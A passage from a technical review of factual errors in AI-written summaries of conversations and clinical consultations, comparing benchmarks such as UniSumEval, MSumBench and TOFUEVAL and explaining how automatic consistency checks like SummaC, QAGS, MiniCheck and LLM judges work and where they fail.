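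*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found scribes mistranscribing drugs and diagnoses. Stanciuc counts 27 scribes in use, none of them regulated as a medical device. Fox and colleagues cite two other reports from 2026. In one, the US Government Accountability Office found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy. The other, an evaluation at Oxford University Hospitals, compared four products in live use and found that accuracy depended more on the clinical workflow than on the product.

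### Severity

A simple error rate gives a wrong appointment time the same weight as a wrong dose. GPT-5's result on OmniCSEval's healthcare conversations, where 96.5% of facts were supported, has this limitation. To account for severity, Taylor and colleagues asked physicians to rate each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if nobody corrected it).

| Severity | Example from the drafts |
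|---|---|
| 0 | Advice on substance abuse that the doctor never gave |
| 1 | A doctor's remark about a side effect, attributed to the patient |
| 2 | A spouse's anxiety medication, listed as the patient's |
| 3 | A false statement that the patient was taking methadone |
| 4 | An instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan |
| 5 | A false statement that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug |

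Errors rated 4 or 5 appeared in 19 of the 356 drafts, or 5.3%. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts from the two months would have contained one. The ratings are subjective, and another physician might well rate a false record of methadone higher than 3.

Rare errors can be serious. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, tested a scribe that used video as well as sound on simulated medication histories. It got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong (2%), including one where it recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergy. In a consultation about chest pain, Fox and colleagues found that a scribe had recorded an aspirin allergy when the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible. If the patient were having a heart attack, a doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin the patient needed.

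Omissions deserve more attention in medical notes than in ordinary summaries. A chat summary can leave out a detail and still be faithful, but if a note leaves out a symptom or allergy, a doctor may assume the patient doesn't have it.

Researchers also disagree about whether a medically reasonable inference, such as a likely diagnosis that the doctor never stated, is an error. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), Fox and colleagues at a documentation company had a language model accept any inference that a trained clinician would draw. They report that this reduced the flagged rate on the same notes from 35.2% to 9.1%. An unsupported drug, dose or procedure still counted as a hallucination, which protects against some of the most dangerous errors. But an inferred diagnosis can also be wrong, and a later doctor could mistake it for the first doctor's opinion.

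Few studies of medical summarisation assess harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed risks to patient safety.

### General-purpose detectors on clinical notes

Automatic detectors could help doctors find errors, but most were developed on other kinds of text. In *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, BN, Shing and colleagues (2025) tested them on summaries of consultations. Natural hallucinations are rare and unpredictable, so the researchers also created some artificially by removing facts from the source. For example, if they cut the exchange about smoking from a transcript, a statement in the note that the patient smokes becomes unsupported, and the researchers know exactly where the error is. A separate dataset contained hallucinations that language models had produced without this manipulation.

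The general-purpose detectors performed poorly, and doing well on the artificial errors did not reliably predict doing well on the natural ones. This may be because removing a fact from the transcript leaves no mention of it, whereas a natural error may distort something the transcript does mention. A detector that looks for related words in the transcript could catch the invented smoker but miss the chest pain that Ms Reid denied.

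BN and colleagues then used the artificial errors to develop detectors that count unsupported facts with a language model. The detectors also worked well on the natural errors. Artificial errors can therefore be useful for building a detector, but testing whether it will work in practice requires natural ones.

Missing facts are harder to detect than added or altered ones. Fox and colleagues describe a companion study in which language models had to distinguish notes with errors from notes without them. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

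### What doctors catch before signing

British regulation depends on doctors checking the drafts. According to Fox and colleagues, the medicines regulator does not treat a scribe that summarises consultations for a clinician's review as a medical device. But none of the studies described here measured how many errors doctors correct before they sign the notes.

The closest evidence comes from a vendor's simulation study by Bergman and colleagues (2026), which Fox and colleagues cite. Clinicians working without automated help found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer flagged 24.4% of the same notes. If every flag was right, which is a big assumption, the clinicians missed about three quarters of the faulty notes. In another study by Bergman's group, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and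 1 is perfect.

Editing records are weak evidence about missed errors. At Davis, physicians left 14.9% of 960 drafts unchanged, but many of these may have needed no changes, since 68% of the drafts they rated had lost no points. The typical draft had 9% of its words changed, but the records don't separate factual corrections from changes of style.

Some errors get past the doctor. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports that a woman who had agreed to AI transcription of her appointment later found a false claim about her drug use in a medical letter.

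## Whether dialogue is harder than other text: comparisons under one method

Studies that score conversations and other texts by the same method do not show that dialogue in general leads to more errors. Strong models summarise booking conversations at least as faithfully as most articles, but most of these models do worse on city council meetings. The studies disagree about everyday chats. The much larger gap that researchers have reported between dialogue and news comes from comparing two very different studies.

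### The comparison of 23% with 5%

Ferracane and colleagues contrast GPT-4's error rate of about 23% on dialogue with a rate of under 5% for GPT-3 on news. The news figure comes from Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues' *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023). They asked for three-sentence summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and one-sentence summaries of 100 XSum articles. Three crowdworkers judged whether each summary was faithful, yes or no, and the table gives the share of "yes" answers.

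| Author of the summary | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct Davinci, no examples in the prompt | 99% | 97% |
| Instruct Davinci, five examples in the prompt | 98% | 77% |
| PEGASUS, fine-tuned | 97% | 57% |
| BRIO, another fine-tuned model | 94% | 58% |
| Human reference | 84% | 37% |

Instruct Davinci is a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and the "under 5%" refers to its results without examples.

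The crowdworkers were probably more lenient than the fact-checkers who marked every unsupported passage in GPT-4's dialogue summaries. The crowdworkers judged XSum's references unfaithful 63% of the time, whereas Maynez and colleagues found unsupported material in 77% of them, even though they required three annotators to agree. The fact-checkers also counted plausible guesses as errors. Without these, GPT-4's error rate would be about 14%. GPT-4 had no length limit, so its summaries could contain more statements.

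These differences may not explain the whole gap. GPT-4 is the stronger model, so it should have made fewer errors than GPT-3 under equal conditions. Dialogue may also be harder to summarise accurately. Zhang and colleagues found that Instruct Davinci copied much more from the articles than freelance writers did, and copying makes errors less likely. A model can't copy "I'll pick him up" into a third-person summary without identifying who "I" and "him" are.

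In the same news study, Instruct Davinci's error rate on XSum rose from 3% to 23%, the same as GPT-4's rate on dialogue, when the prompt included five XSum references as examples. Older models had errors in 73% to 97% of their XSum summaries, compared with the 26% to 58% that Gao and colleagues found for fine-tuned models on dialogue, which would make news harder than dialogue.

### Nine domains in UniSumEval

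*UniSumEval* applies one procedure to nine domains. Four are dialogue: everyday conversations from DialogSum, hotel and train bookings, interviews from MediaSum and council meetings from MeetingBank. The other five are news, how-to articles, government reports, medical papers and science fiction. Nine models summarised 25 texts from each domain, and three crowdworkers judged every summary sentence. The table gives the average percentage of sentences without a factual error.

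| Model | Short non-dialogue | Short dialogue | Long non-dialogue | Long dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 87.6 | 81.5 | 89.5 | 77.9 |
| Flan-T5 | 90.4 | 72.3 | 83.3 | 75.4 |
| Phi-2 | 72.3 | 86.8 | 84.5 | 81.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 96.3 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 86.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 95.9 | 94.7 | 96.9 | 92.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97.7 | 96.1 | 97.0 | 95.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 95.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 93.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 97.3 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 92.6 |
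| Claude 2.1 | 96.3 | 98.4 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Average | 92.1 | 91.0 | 93.1 | 88.0 |

All nine models did worse on long dialogue than on other long texts. The dialogues were shorter, so length can't explain the difference. Interviews averaged about 1,600 words and meetings about 1,000, compared with 3,200 to 6,300 for the other long texts. The types of error also differed. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1 almost never stated a wrong relationship between people or things, except in summaries of long dialogue.

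On short texts there was no consistent difference. Five models did worse on dialogue and four did better, including the three proprietary ones.

BART and Flan-T5 scored lower on dialogue than on non-dialogue, for both short and long texts, but this comparison is unfair because the researchers used versions fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail for the non-dialogue texts and on SAMSum for the conversations. Models trained on short chats therefore had to summarise council meetings. Without BART and Flan-T5, the average for short texts is 95.0% on dialogue and 93.0% on non-dialogue. For long texts, dialogue still scores lower, at 91.2% compared with 95.1%.

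The gap is also much smaller when errors are counted per summary rather than per sentence. The error rate per sentence is 74% higher for long dialogues than for long non-dialogue texts. But judging by their word counts, the dialogue summaries had about four sentences and the non-dialogue summaries about six. If errors are independent, the average scores imply an error in roughly 40% of the dialogue summaries and 35% of the non-dialogue summaries.

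### How the choice of texts and the labels affect UniSumEval

The researchers deliberately chose texts that provoke errors. They sampled 200 texts per domain, had all nine models summarise them, and used Claude 2.1 to check the summaries for errors. A text qualified if at least one of its summaries appeared to contain an error. Of the 1,800 texts, 1,199 qualified, and they kept 25 from each domain.

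This selection could hide a real difference between dialogue and other text. If twice as many conversations as articles were difficult, the benchmark would still contain 25 difficult texts from each domain. The share of texts that qualified in each domain would better measure how often models have trouble with it. Selection could also distort comparisons between short and long texts. A long summary gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so most long texts may have qualified, while the short texts that qualified may be unusually hard.

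The samples are small too. GPT-4-turbo's 99.0% on short dialogue combines a perfect score on bookings with 98.0% on everyday conversations. One wrong sentence in a two-sentence summary could produce that 98.0%. The score of 92.6% on long dialogue reflects more errors, but it comes from only 50 conversations.

Finally, the human labels were not fully independent. The crowdworkers saw Claude 2.1's verdict on each sentence and its reasons, although Claude 2.1 was also one of the nine summarisers and was rated the most faithful, at 97.4%. The crowdworkers rejected about 19% of the errors it reported. But Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) later had two experts relabel a sample of 624 sentences for *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*. Measured against the experts' labels, the original labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on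 faulty sentences and on correct ones) of only 80%. In 95% of the mistakes, the crowdworkers had agreed with Claude 2.1's verdict.

### Bookings and meetings in MSumBench

Min and colleagues built a benchmark, MSumBench, with six of the same corpora and newer models. To make annotators less dependent on a single AI judgement, they showed them a debate in which one language-model agent argued for each summary sentence, another argued against it, and a third gave a provisional verdict. The resulting labels had a balanced accuracy of 93% by the same expert check.

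The table gives the percentage of error-free sentences in English summaries, again for 25 texts per domain. The proprietary models are GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the open-weight ones are Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

| Domain | Average source length in words | Three proprietary models | Three open-weight models | BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 504 | 89.4 | 92.6 | 93.9 |
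| Medical papers | 2,360 | 83.6 | 80.6 | 76.3 |
| Government reports | 3,401 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 83.0 |
| Bookings | 243 | 95.6 | 91.5 | 76.0 |
| Interviews | 1,109 | 89.7 | 88.1 | 85.9 |
| Meetings | 547 | 78.4 | 74.8 | 50.3 |

The proprietary models averaged 87.9% over the three dialogue domains, slightly above their 86.6% on documents. The open-weight models scored lower on dialogue (84.8%) than on documents (87.5%). For the proprietary models, the type of conversation mattered much more than whether the text was a conversation, since their scores differed by 17 points between bookings and meetings but by only 1.3 points between dialogue and documents.

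The meetings were about as long as the news articles, but the proprietary models scored 11 points lower on them and the open-weight models 18 points lower. This could be an effect of conversation, but council meetings also have their own procedures and vocabulary, which may be less common in training data than news. Bookings are probably easy because the speakers have to state every time, place and price.

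Even this comparison depends on the language. The researchers also translated all the texts into Chinese and had the models write Chinese summaries. In Chinese, the proprietary models scored 77.8% on dialogue and 83.1% on documents, which reverses their English result. Translation may have made the conversations harder to follow, but the researchers did not test this.

BART's results show how uncertain scores for a single domain are. The same version of BART scored 74.7% on MeetingBank in *UniSumEval* but 50.3% on it in MSumBench. BART takes no prompt, so the difference can only have come from the sample of meetings, the labelling, or any randomness in how the model generated its summaries.

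 That is a difference of 24 points for one model on one corpus, larger than most of the gaps between domains.

### Chats, news and other genres

Automatic labelling allows larger samples. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) had four small models summarise news and SAMSum chats, and used GPT-4o to mark unsupported passages in almost 112,000 summaries. This Huang is not the author of the 2021 survey. The table gives the share of summaries with at least one marked passage.

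| Model | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64% | 70% | 83% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 55% | 56% | 52% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22% | 39% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 25% | 30% |

The two Llama models had their highest error rates on chats, but the other two models had theirs on XSum. Nobody checked GPT-4o's labels against human judgements. The number of labelled summaries also varies widely between models, so the models may not have summarised the same texts.

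After the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on faithful summaries written by it and the other models, the gap between SAMSum's chats and XSum disappeared. GPT-4o rated the new summaries 4.58 out of 5 for consistency on SAMSum, 4.59 on XSum and 4.73 on CNN/DailyMail.

Liu and Zeldes (2023), in *GUMSum*, controlled length more closely. Their 213 texts come from 12 spoken and written genres and average about 960 tokens. Every human summary is a single sentence written to the same rules. The models struggled with conversations, but also with web forums and how-to guides. Fine-tuning BRIO on only 165 of the texts helped most with genres unlike news, including conversations. This suggests that unfamiliarity with a genre causes part of the difficulty. However, the improvement was in similarity to human summaries, not in error rates.

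Students also checked summaries of 24 of these texts for unsupported content, but 24 texts are too few to give an error rate for each genre. GPT-3 did best, partly because its summaries were short and general. They averaged 138 characters, about half the length of the human ones, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. *GUMsley* (2024), which also covers 12 genres, reports that most models did poorly on both conversation and fiction. BRIO's summaries of fiction in particular mentioned many people and things that were not in the text.

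### Why studies disagree about chats and meetings

In the OmniCSEval benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, nearly every model was least faithful on daily-life chats and most faithful on meetings. In UniSumEval, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo did better on everyday conversations than on meetings, but Claude 2.1 did slightly better on meetings. In MSumBench, meetings were the hardest domain.

GPT-4o was tested in both OmniCSEval and MSumBench, so newer models can't explain the difference in results. In its meeting summaries, 97.6% of facts were supported in OmniCSEval, but only 79.9% of sentences were free of errors in MSumBench.

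The difference between facts and sentences explains only part of this. If each fact has a 97.6% chance of being right and errors are independent, a sentence with $n$ facts is correct with probability $0.976^n$. That probability falls to 79.9% only when $n$ is about nine, and few summary sentences contain that many separate facts.

The meetings differ more. MSumBench uses short segments of council meetings. OmniCSEval uses council meetings, the meetings in QMSum and companies' earnings calls, and its transcripts average over 10,000 tokens. Earnings calls include prepared statements, which may be easier to summarise than a discussion.

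The judges also differ. The language model that scored the facts in OmniCSEval may be too lenient on long transcripts. Human annotators could make the opposite mistake and reject a correct sentence because they missed the passage that supports it. This is less likely in MSumBench, where meetings average only 547 words. Scoring the MSumBench summaries with OmniCSEval's judge would show how much of the disagreement comes from the judges.

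Plausible guesses could account for some of the low scores on chats. In OmniCSEval, 6.9% of GPT-5's facts about daily-life chats were unsupported. If 38% of these were guesses, the same share that Ferracane and colleagues found among the errors they classified, no longer counting them as errors would lower the rate to 4.3%. That is still more than twice GPT-5's 1.8% for meetings, so accepting guesses would not by itself reverse the ranking.

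### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

In all these comparisons, the conversations differ from the other texts in subject as well as form. A decisive test would present the same events once as a conversation and once as a report of the same length. For example, the chat about Lena's new job could be rewritten as a paragraph saying that she starts in Canberra in March, her sister Priya is driving there at the weekend to help her find a flat, and Dan has offered Priya his van.

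The same model would then summarise both versions at the same length. Both versions contain the same facts, so annotators could check every summary against one list without knowing which version it came from. This would prevent their expectations about dialogue from influencing their judgements.

The report would also have to leave out whatever the speakers leave out. If a report of Greg and Betsy's conversation included the fact that Johnny was their son, the model would no longer have to infer it. Researchers could add a third version that fills in such gaps. Comparing it with the plain report would show how many errors come from missing information, and comparing the plain report with the conversation would show how many come from the conversational form.

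*UniSumEval* includes a small paired experiment of this kind on a different question. The researchers replaced details such as phone numbers, addresses and times in its 25 booking conversations with placeholders, and compared summaries of the two versions. GPT-4-turbo's score fell from 100% to 98.0% and BART's from 82.8% to 79.0%. The subject and speakers stayed the same, so neither can explain the drops, but with only 25 conversations the drops could be due to chance.

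A test of dialogue would need many more texts. If 10% of report summaries and 15% of conversation summaries contained an error, researchers would need about 690 summaries of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Pairing the versions could reduce that number if the same events tend to cause errors in both.

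## Automatic checks of factual consistency, 2019 to 2026

Checking summaries by hand is expensive. The human labels for the 2,025 summaries in *UniSumEval* cost more than $30,000, whereas Zhou and colleagues spent about $2,300 to generate 50,400 summaries and score them with language models. However, automatic checks also make errors, and these can be larger than the differences between the summarisers.

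A summary that swaps two speakers is a good test case because it can be false and still score highly on ROUGE. Suppose a correct reference summary of the chat about Lena's new job is "Priya is driving to Canberra at the weekend. Dan has offered to lend a van." A model writes "Dan is driving to Canberra at the weekend. Priya has offered to lend a van." Both of the model's sentences are false, but they contain the same 15 words as the reference, so ROUGE-1 is 1.00. ROUGE-2 is 0.79, because 11 of the 14 word pairs are unchanged, and ROUGE-L is 0.87.

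### Entailment between sentences

One text entails another if a reader of the first would conclude that the second is true. Entailment models estimate how likely this is for a pair of texts, and many checks use them to compare a summary with its source.

FactCC, from *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2020), is a closely related classifier that needs no human labels. A program creates its training data by altering sentences from news articles. It paraphrases sentences to make consistent examples, and makes inconsistent ones by swapping a name, number or pronoun for another, or by adding or removing a "not". BERT then learns to tell the two groups apart, given the article.

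FactCC was trained to detect swapped names, an error similar to a swapped speaker. However, its training texts were news articles, which usually name the person in the sentence, while Priya's message just says "I". When Wang and colleagues tried the released FactCC on SAMSum, it could not make usable predictions. A version they retrained on chats, with swapped speakers among the artificial errors, worked much better.

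*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022) compares sentences instead of whole texts. It computes an entailment score $e_{ij}$ for every source sentence $i$ and summary sentence $j$, which gives a matrix. In its simplest version, SummaC-ZS, the score of a summary with $n$ sentences is the average of the best matches:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i e_{ij}$$

For the swapped summary, the matrix might look like this (the scores are invented):

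| Part of the chat | "Dan is driving to Canberra at the weekend" | "Priya has offered to lend a van" |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's news about the job | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Dan's question about the start | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Priya's plan to drive down | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Dan's offer of the van | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Best match | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The summary scores 0.68, so it could well pass as consistent. Each false sentence has a close match in the chat that differs only in who is speaking, and an entailment model trained on ordinary prose may not connect "I" with the name in front of the message.

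Taking the best match also gives low scores to some true sentences. "Lena starts a job in Canberra in March" is true, but it depends on three parts of the chat: Priya's news, Dan's question about when Lena starts, and the answer "March". No single part entails the whole sentence. If the three parts score 0.35, 0.10 and 0.15, the sentence gets 0.35, because the method can't combine them. A low score can therefore mean either that a sentence is false or that its evidence is spread across the chat.

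SummaC-Conv, a second version, uses the distribution of all the scores in a column instead of only the highest, but each score still comes from a single source sentence. *AlignScore* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares each summary sentence with blocks of about 350 tokens. A short chat fits into one block, so the model processes the question and the answer together. It must still resolve who "I" refers to, and in a long meeting the evidence may be spread across different blocks.

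### Questions and answers

Another group of checks turns the summary into questions. QAGS, from *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Alex Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020), works in three steps:

1. A model generates questions from the summary.
2. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
3. The score is the average overlap between the two answers.

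For the swapped summary, one question might be "Who is driving to Canberra?" The answer from the summary is "Dan" and the answer from the chat is "Priya", so the check finds the error. Another question might be "What has Priya offered to lend?" The answer from the summary is "a van". The answering model may also answer "a van" from the chat, even though Dan made the offer there. If half the questions are about the people and half about the things, this false summary could score 0.5.

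*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2022) improves the components of this method. It also checks whether the source contains an answer to a question. This check matters for the question about Priya's offer, which has a false premise.

Question-based checks of dialogue summaries depend on a model that can find answers in conversation. Wang and colleagues tested one such check, FEQA by Durmus and colleagues, on SAMSum and found it a poor measure of the summarisers' quality. They attributed this to its question and answer models, which were designed for documents.

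### MiniCheck, single facts and LLM judges

*MiniCheck* (2024), by Liyan Tang (who also worked on *TOFUEVAL*), Philippe Laban and Greg Durrett, trains a small model to handle scattered evidence. GPT-4 wrote the artificial training documents so that many claims need information from more than one sentence and are no longer supported if one of those sentences is missing. The trained model judges whether a document supports a claim, at a much lower cost than GPT-4.

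Fact-by-fact verification, as in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) and later OmniCSEval, splits the summary into single claims and checks each one. The swapped summary might contain three claims: that Dan is driving to Canberra, that the drive is at the weekend, and that Priya has offered a van. Only the second is supported, so the summary scores 33%, although neither of its sentences is correct.

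Splitting text into claims can itself introduce errors. *UniSumEval* found that FActScore's results were almost unrelated to the human scores in every domain. It attributes this to the model that did the splitting, which often produced overlapping or wrong claims that misled the checker. Splitting seems less of a problem with newer models, since other models rejected very few of the claims that DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted for OmniCSEval.

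An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to decide whether the source supports a summary. It can give a yes or no for each sentence, or rate the whole summary, as in *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023). Because it can read the entire chat at once, it may be able to connect scattered evidence and keep track of changing speakers, but whether it does so correctly has to be tested.

The instructions given to a model strongly affect how well it detects factual errors. In *TOFUEVAL*, Tang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. On summaries of the main topics of council meetings, GPT-4 reached 74.7% when it judged each sentence separately and a summary counted as inconsistent if any sentence failed. It reached 56.6% when it judged each summary as a whole.

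GPT-4 also gave almost the same answers when the researchers repeated the test, with a kappa of at least 0.90 between runs. Kappas for GPT-3.5-Turbo and four open models ranged from 0.29 to 0.59. When GPT-4 correctly flagged a sentence, its explanation of the error was right 80% of the time, compared with 40% to 60% for the other models. This comparison used only 20 sentences per model.

### FacEval and the probability of a correct summary

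Wang and colleagues took a different approach in FacEval, which tests the summariser without reading any summary it has written. For each SAMSum chat, a program creates corrupted versions of a correct summary by swapping speakers, other names, pronouns, dates or numbers, or by changing a negation. The summariser then computes how probable each version is. For a summary $S$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$ and a dialogue $D$, the score is

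$$G(S) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, D)$$

Dividing by $L$ keeps length alone from lowering a summary's score. FacEval compares every correct summary of a chat with every corrupted one and counts how often the correct one has the higher score. If the correct summary of Priya's chat gets −0.9 and the swapped one gets −1.1, the model passes that comparison. With two correct summaries (the reference and a paraphrase) and three corrupted ones, there are six comparisons, and a model that passes five scores 83%. A model that ignored the dialogue would score about 50% on speaker swaps.

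The larger version of BART ranked the correct summary above one with swapped speakers in 84.2% of comparisons, and the smallest T5 did so in 69.7%. A medium-sized T5 ranked the correct summary higher in 79.9% of the speaker comparisons, 88.3% of those with swapped pronouns and 86.8% of those testing negation. Speaker swaps were therefore harder for this model to detect than pronoun swaps, which fits other evidence that changes of speaker cause errors in dialogue summaries.

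To test FacEval, the researchers trained 164 models whose order of quality they could assume in advance. They trained about half on different amounts of SAMSum's training data, from 5% to 100%, and the rest on data in which they had corrupted a varying share of the dialogues. FacEval's ranking had an average correlation of 0.96 with the expected order, where 1 is perfect.

This result is weaker than it looks. The program used the same kinds of swap to corrupt the training dialogues and the test summaries, which gave FacEval an advantage. ROUGE-2 also reached 0.94, although it barely changes when speakers are swapped. Ranking models that differ greatly in their training is much easier than finding an error in one summary.

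FacEval also can't measure an error rate, because a model may assign a higher probability to the correct summary than to the swapped one and still generate a third summary with a different mistake. The method also requires the model's probabilities, which developers of proprietary models often don't provide.

### Tests on news, chats and meetings

Pagnoni and colleagues used FRANK's human labels to test automatic metrics on news summaries. They calculated partial correlations, which remove the effect of known differences between groups of summaries. Without this correction, a metric could seem to detect errors just by giving lower scores to XSum summaries, which were wrong more than twice as often as CNN/DailyMail summaries. After the correction, no metric correlated strongly with the human labels.

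AggreFact, from *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Liyan Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022), combines nine sets of human labels for news summaries and groups the summaries by the age of the model that wrote them. Much of the recent progress in detecting errors was on summaries by older models. The checks had become better at finding errors that newer models rarely make, so their average score over all the summaries overstated how well they would work on summaries by newer models.

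In *DialSummEval*, Gao and Wan (2022) collected human ratings of 14 systems' summaries of chat dialogues from SAMSum. They used the ratings to re-examine 18 kinds of metric and found that ROUGE and similar measures were poor guides to factual consistency. The ratings apply to whole summaries, so they can't show which sentence a metric misjudged.

*What's under the hood* (Kirstein et al., 2024) compared common metrics with human judgements of particular errors in QMSum meeting summaries. The correlations were weak to moderate. In about a third of cases, summaries with more of the error tended to score better, so using such a metric to choose between two systems could favour the worse one.

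### TofuEval and UniSumEval

Two benchmarks from 2024 seem to contradict each other. Tang and colleagues concluded in *TOFUEVAL* that specialised checks such as AlignScore find errors in dialogue summaries better than most LLM judges. *UniSumEval* concluded that LLM judges agree with people much better than specialised checks do.

The table gives the balanced accuracy per sentence in *TOFUEVAL*, in percent.

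| Check | Interviews, main topics | Interviews, marginal topics | Meetings, main topics | Meetings, marginal topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 66.1 | 73.9 | 63.9 | 80.6 |
| SummaC-Conv | 67.6 | 73.0 | 62.6 | 77.3 |
| QAFactEval | 53.9 | 74.0 | 58.0 | 75.8 |
| AlignScore | 69.2 | 76.2 | 61.2 | 78.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61.6 | 68.9 | 56.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 67.5 | 90.3 |

Four open models with 13 to 33 billion parameters scored between 48% and 62%, hardly better than guessing. Errors on marginal topics were easier to find, probably because most added material from outside the conversation. Every check detected such additions fairly well except GPT-3.5-Turbo, which found only half.

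*UniSumEval* instead reports the correlation between each check's score for a summary and the human score, which is the percentage of sentences without an error. The first two rows are LLM judges that use GPT-4-turbo. G-Eval rates the whole summary, and G-Eval+ judges each sentence.

| Check | Everyday conversations | Interviews | Meetings | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
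| G-Eval+ | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| MiniCheck | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| QAFactEval | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| SummaC-Conv | −0.11 | −0.21 | −0.08 | 0.07 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

MiniCheck was nearly useless on meetings by this measure, and even ROUGE-1 had a higher correlation.

Much of the conflict between the two studies disappears when the judge models are considered separately. GPT-4 was also the best check in six of *TOFUEVAL*'s eight comparisons, counting those for whole summaries. The LLM judges that did worse than the specialised checks were GPT-3.5-Turbo and the small open models, and *UniSumEval* tested no judge of that kind. In both studies, then, a model of GPT-4's class is usually the best choice, but the size of its lead over the specialised checks differs.

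The measures explain some of that. *TOFUEVAL* chose each specialised check's threshold on a separate part of the same benchmark, which gave these checks some help that the LLM judges didn't have. Correlation uses no threshold, and any variation in the scores of correct summaries lowers it. Suppose a check gives nine perfect summaries scores spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.90, and gives 0.40 to a tenth that has errors in half its sentences. A threshold of 0.45 sorts all ten correctly, but the correlation with the human scores is only 0.59.

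The choice of texts and the labelling probably favoured the LLM judges in *UniSumEval*. Claude 2.1 screened the texts, which may have removed those whose errors only a person would notice. The crowdworkers also saw Claude's verdicts. If these influenced their labels, another language model that gives similar verdicts would seem more accurate than it is. GPT-4-turbo also wrote one ninth of the summaries it judged.

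None of these differences is likely to explain the whole gap between 0.60 and 0.05. But MiniCheck's result is unusually low for a specialised check. AlignScore reached 0.38 on the same meetings, and its ranking of the nine summarisers correlated at 0.65 with the human ranking, compared with 0.80 for G-Eval. *UniSumEval* is therefore good evidence against relying on MiniCheck for meetings, but weaker against specialised checks in general.

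### How well the annotators agreed

All these tests treat human labels as correct, although annotators often disagree. In *TOFUEVAL*, two linguists judging the same sentences reached a kappa of 0.42 on interviews and 0.34 on meetings. *UniSumEval* reports 0.40 for *TOFUEVAL*, using Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure of agreement. Agreement among *UniSumEval*'s own crowdworkers averaged 0.60, and was 0.65 on meetings.

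The AI assistance accounts for the difference in agreement, as crowdworkers are unlikely to be better at this task than professional linguists. In a separate test, agreement was 0.28 when the interface only highlighted relevant passages of the source. It rose to 0.55 when annotators also saw the AI's verdict, and to 0.63 when the verdict came with reasons. The verdicts may have helped annotators find errors they would have missed, but annotators who follow the same verdict will also agree when it is wrong.

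The researchers tried to prevent this with attention checks, in which the AI's verdict was sometimes deliberately wrong. These checks catch people who accept every verdict, but not those who defer to the AI only when they are unsure. The later relabelling by Min and colleagues suggests that people often deferred when unsure.

The labels in *TOFUEVAL* are more reliable than a kappa of 0.34 suggests. Annotators had to explain every error they reported, and the researchers read the explanations and removed mistaken reports. However, this review could not recover errors that the annotators had overlooked, so a judge that correctly flags one of them is scored as raising a false alarm.

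### Plausible guesses

Ferracane and colleagues tested factual consistency checks on GPT-4 and Alpaca summaries of short chats and conversations, and on older summaries by BART and similar models. The figures are balanced accuracies, in percent.

| Check | Older fine-tuned models | GPT-4 and Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| SummaC-ZS | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| SummaC-Conv | 51.2 | 46.9 |
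| ChatGPT, one yes-or-no question | 73.0 | 60.3 |
| ChatGPT, a prompt for each error type, with examples | 75.6 | 70.3 |

ChatGPT's simple check was 13 points less accurate on the newer summaries. AggreFact found the same pattern in news, and circumstantial inference is a likely reason. When GPT-4 calls Johnny "their son", a judge has to detect that nobody in the chat said so, even though the guess is plausible and a language model would probably make it too.

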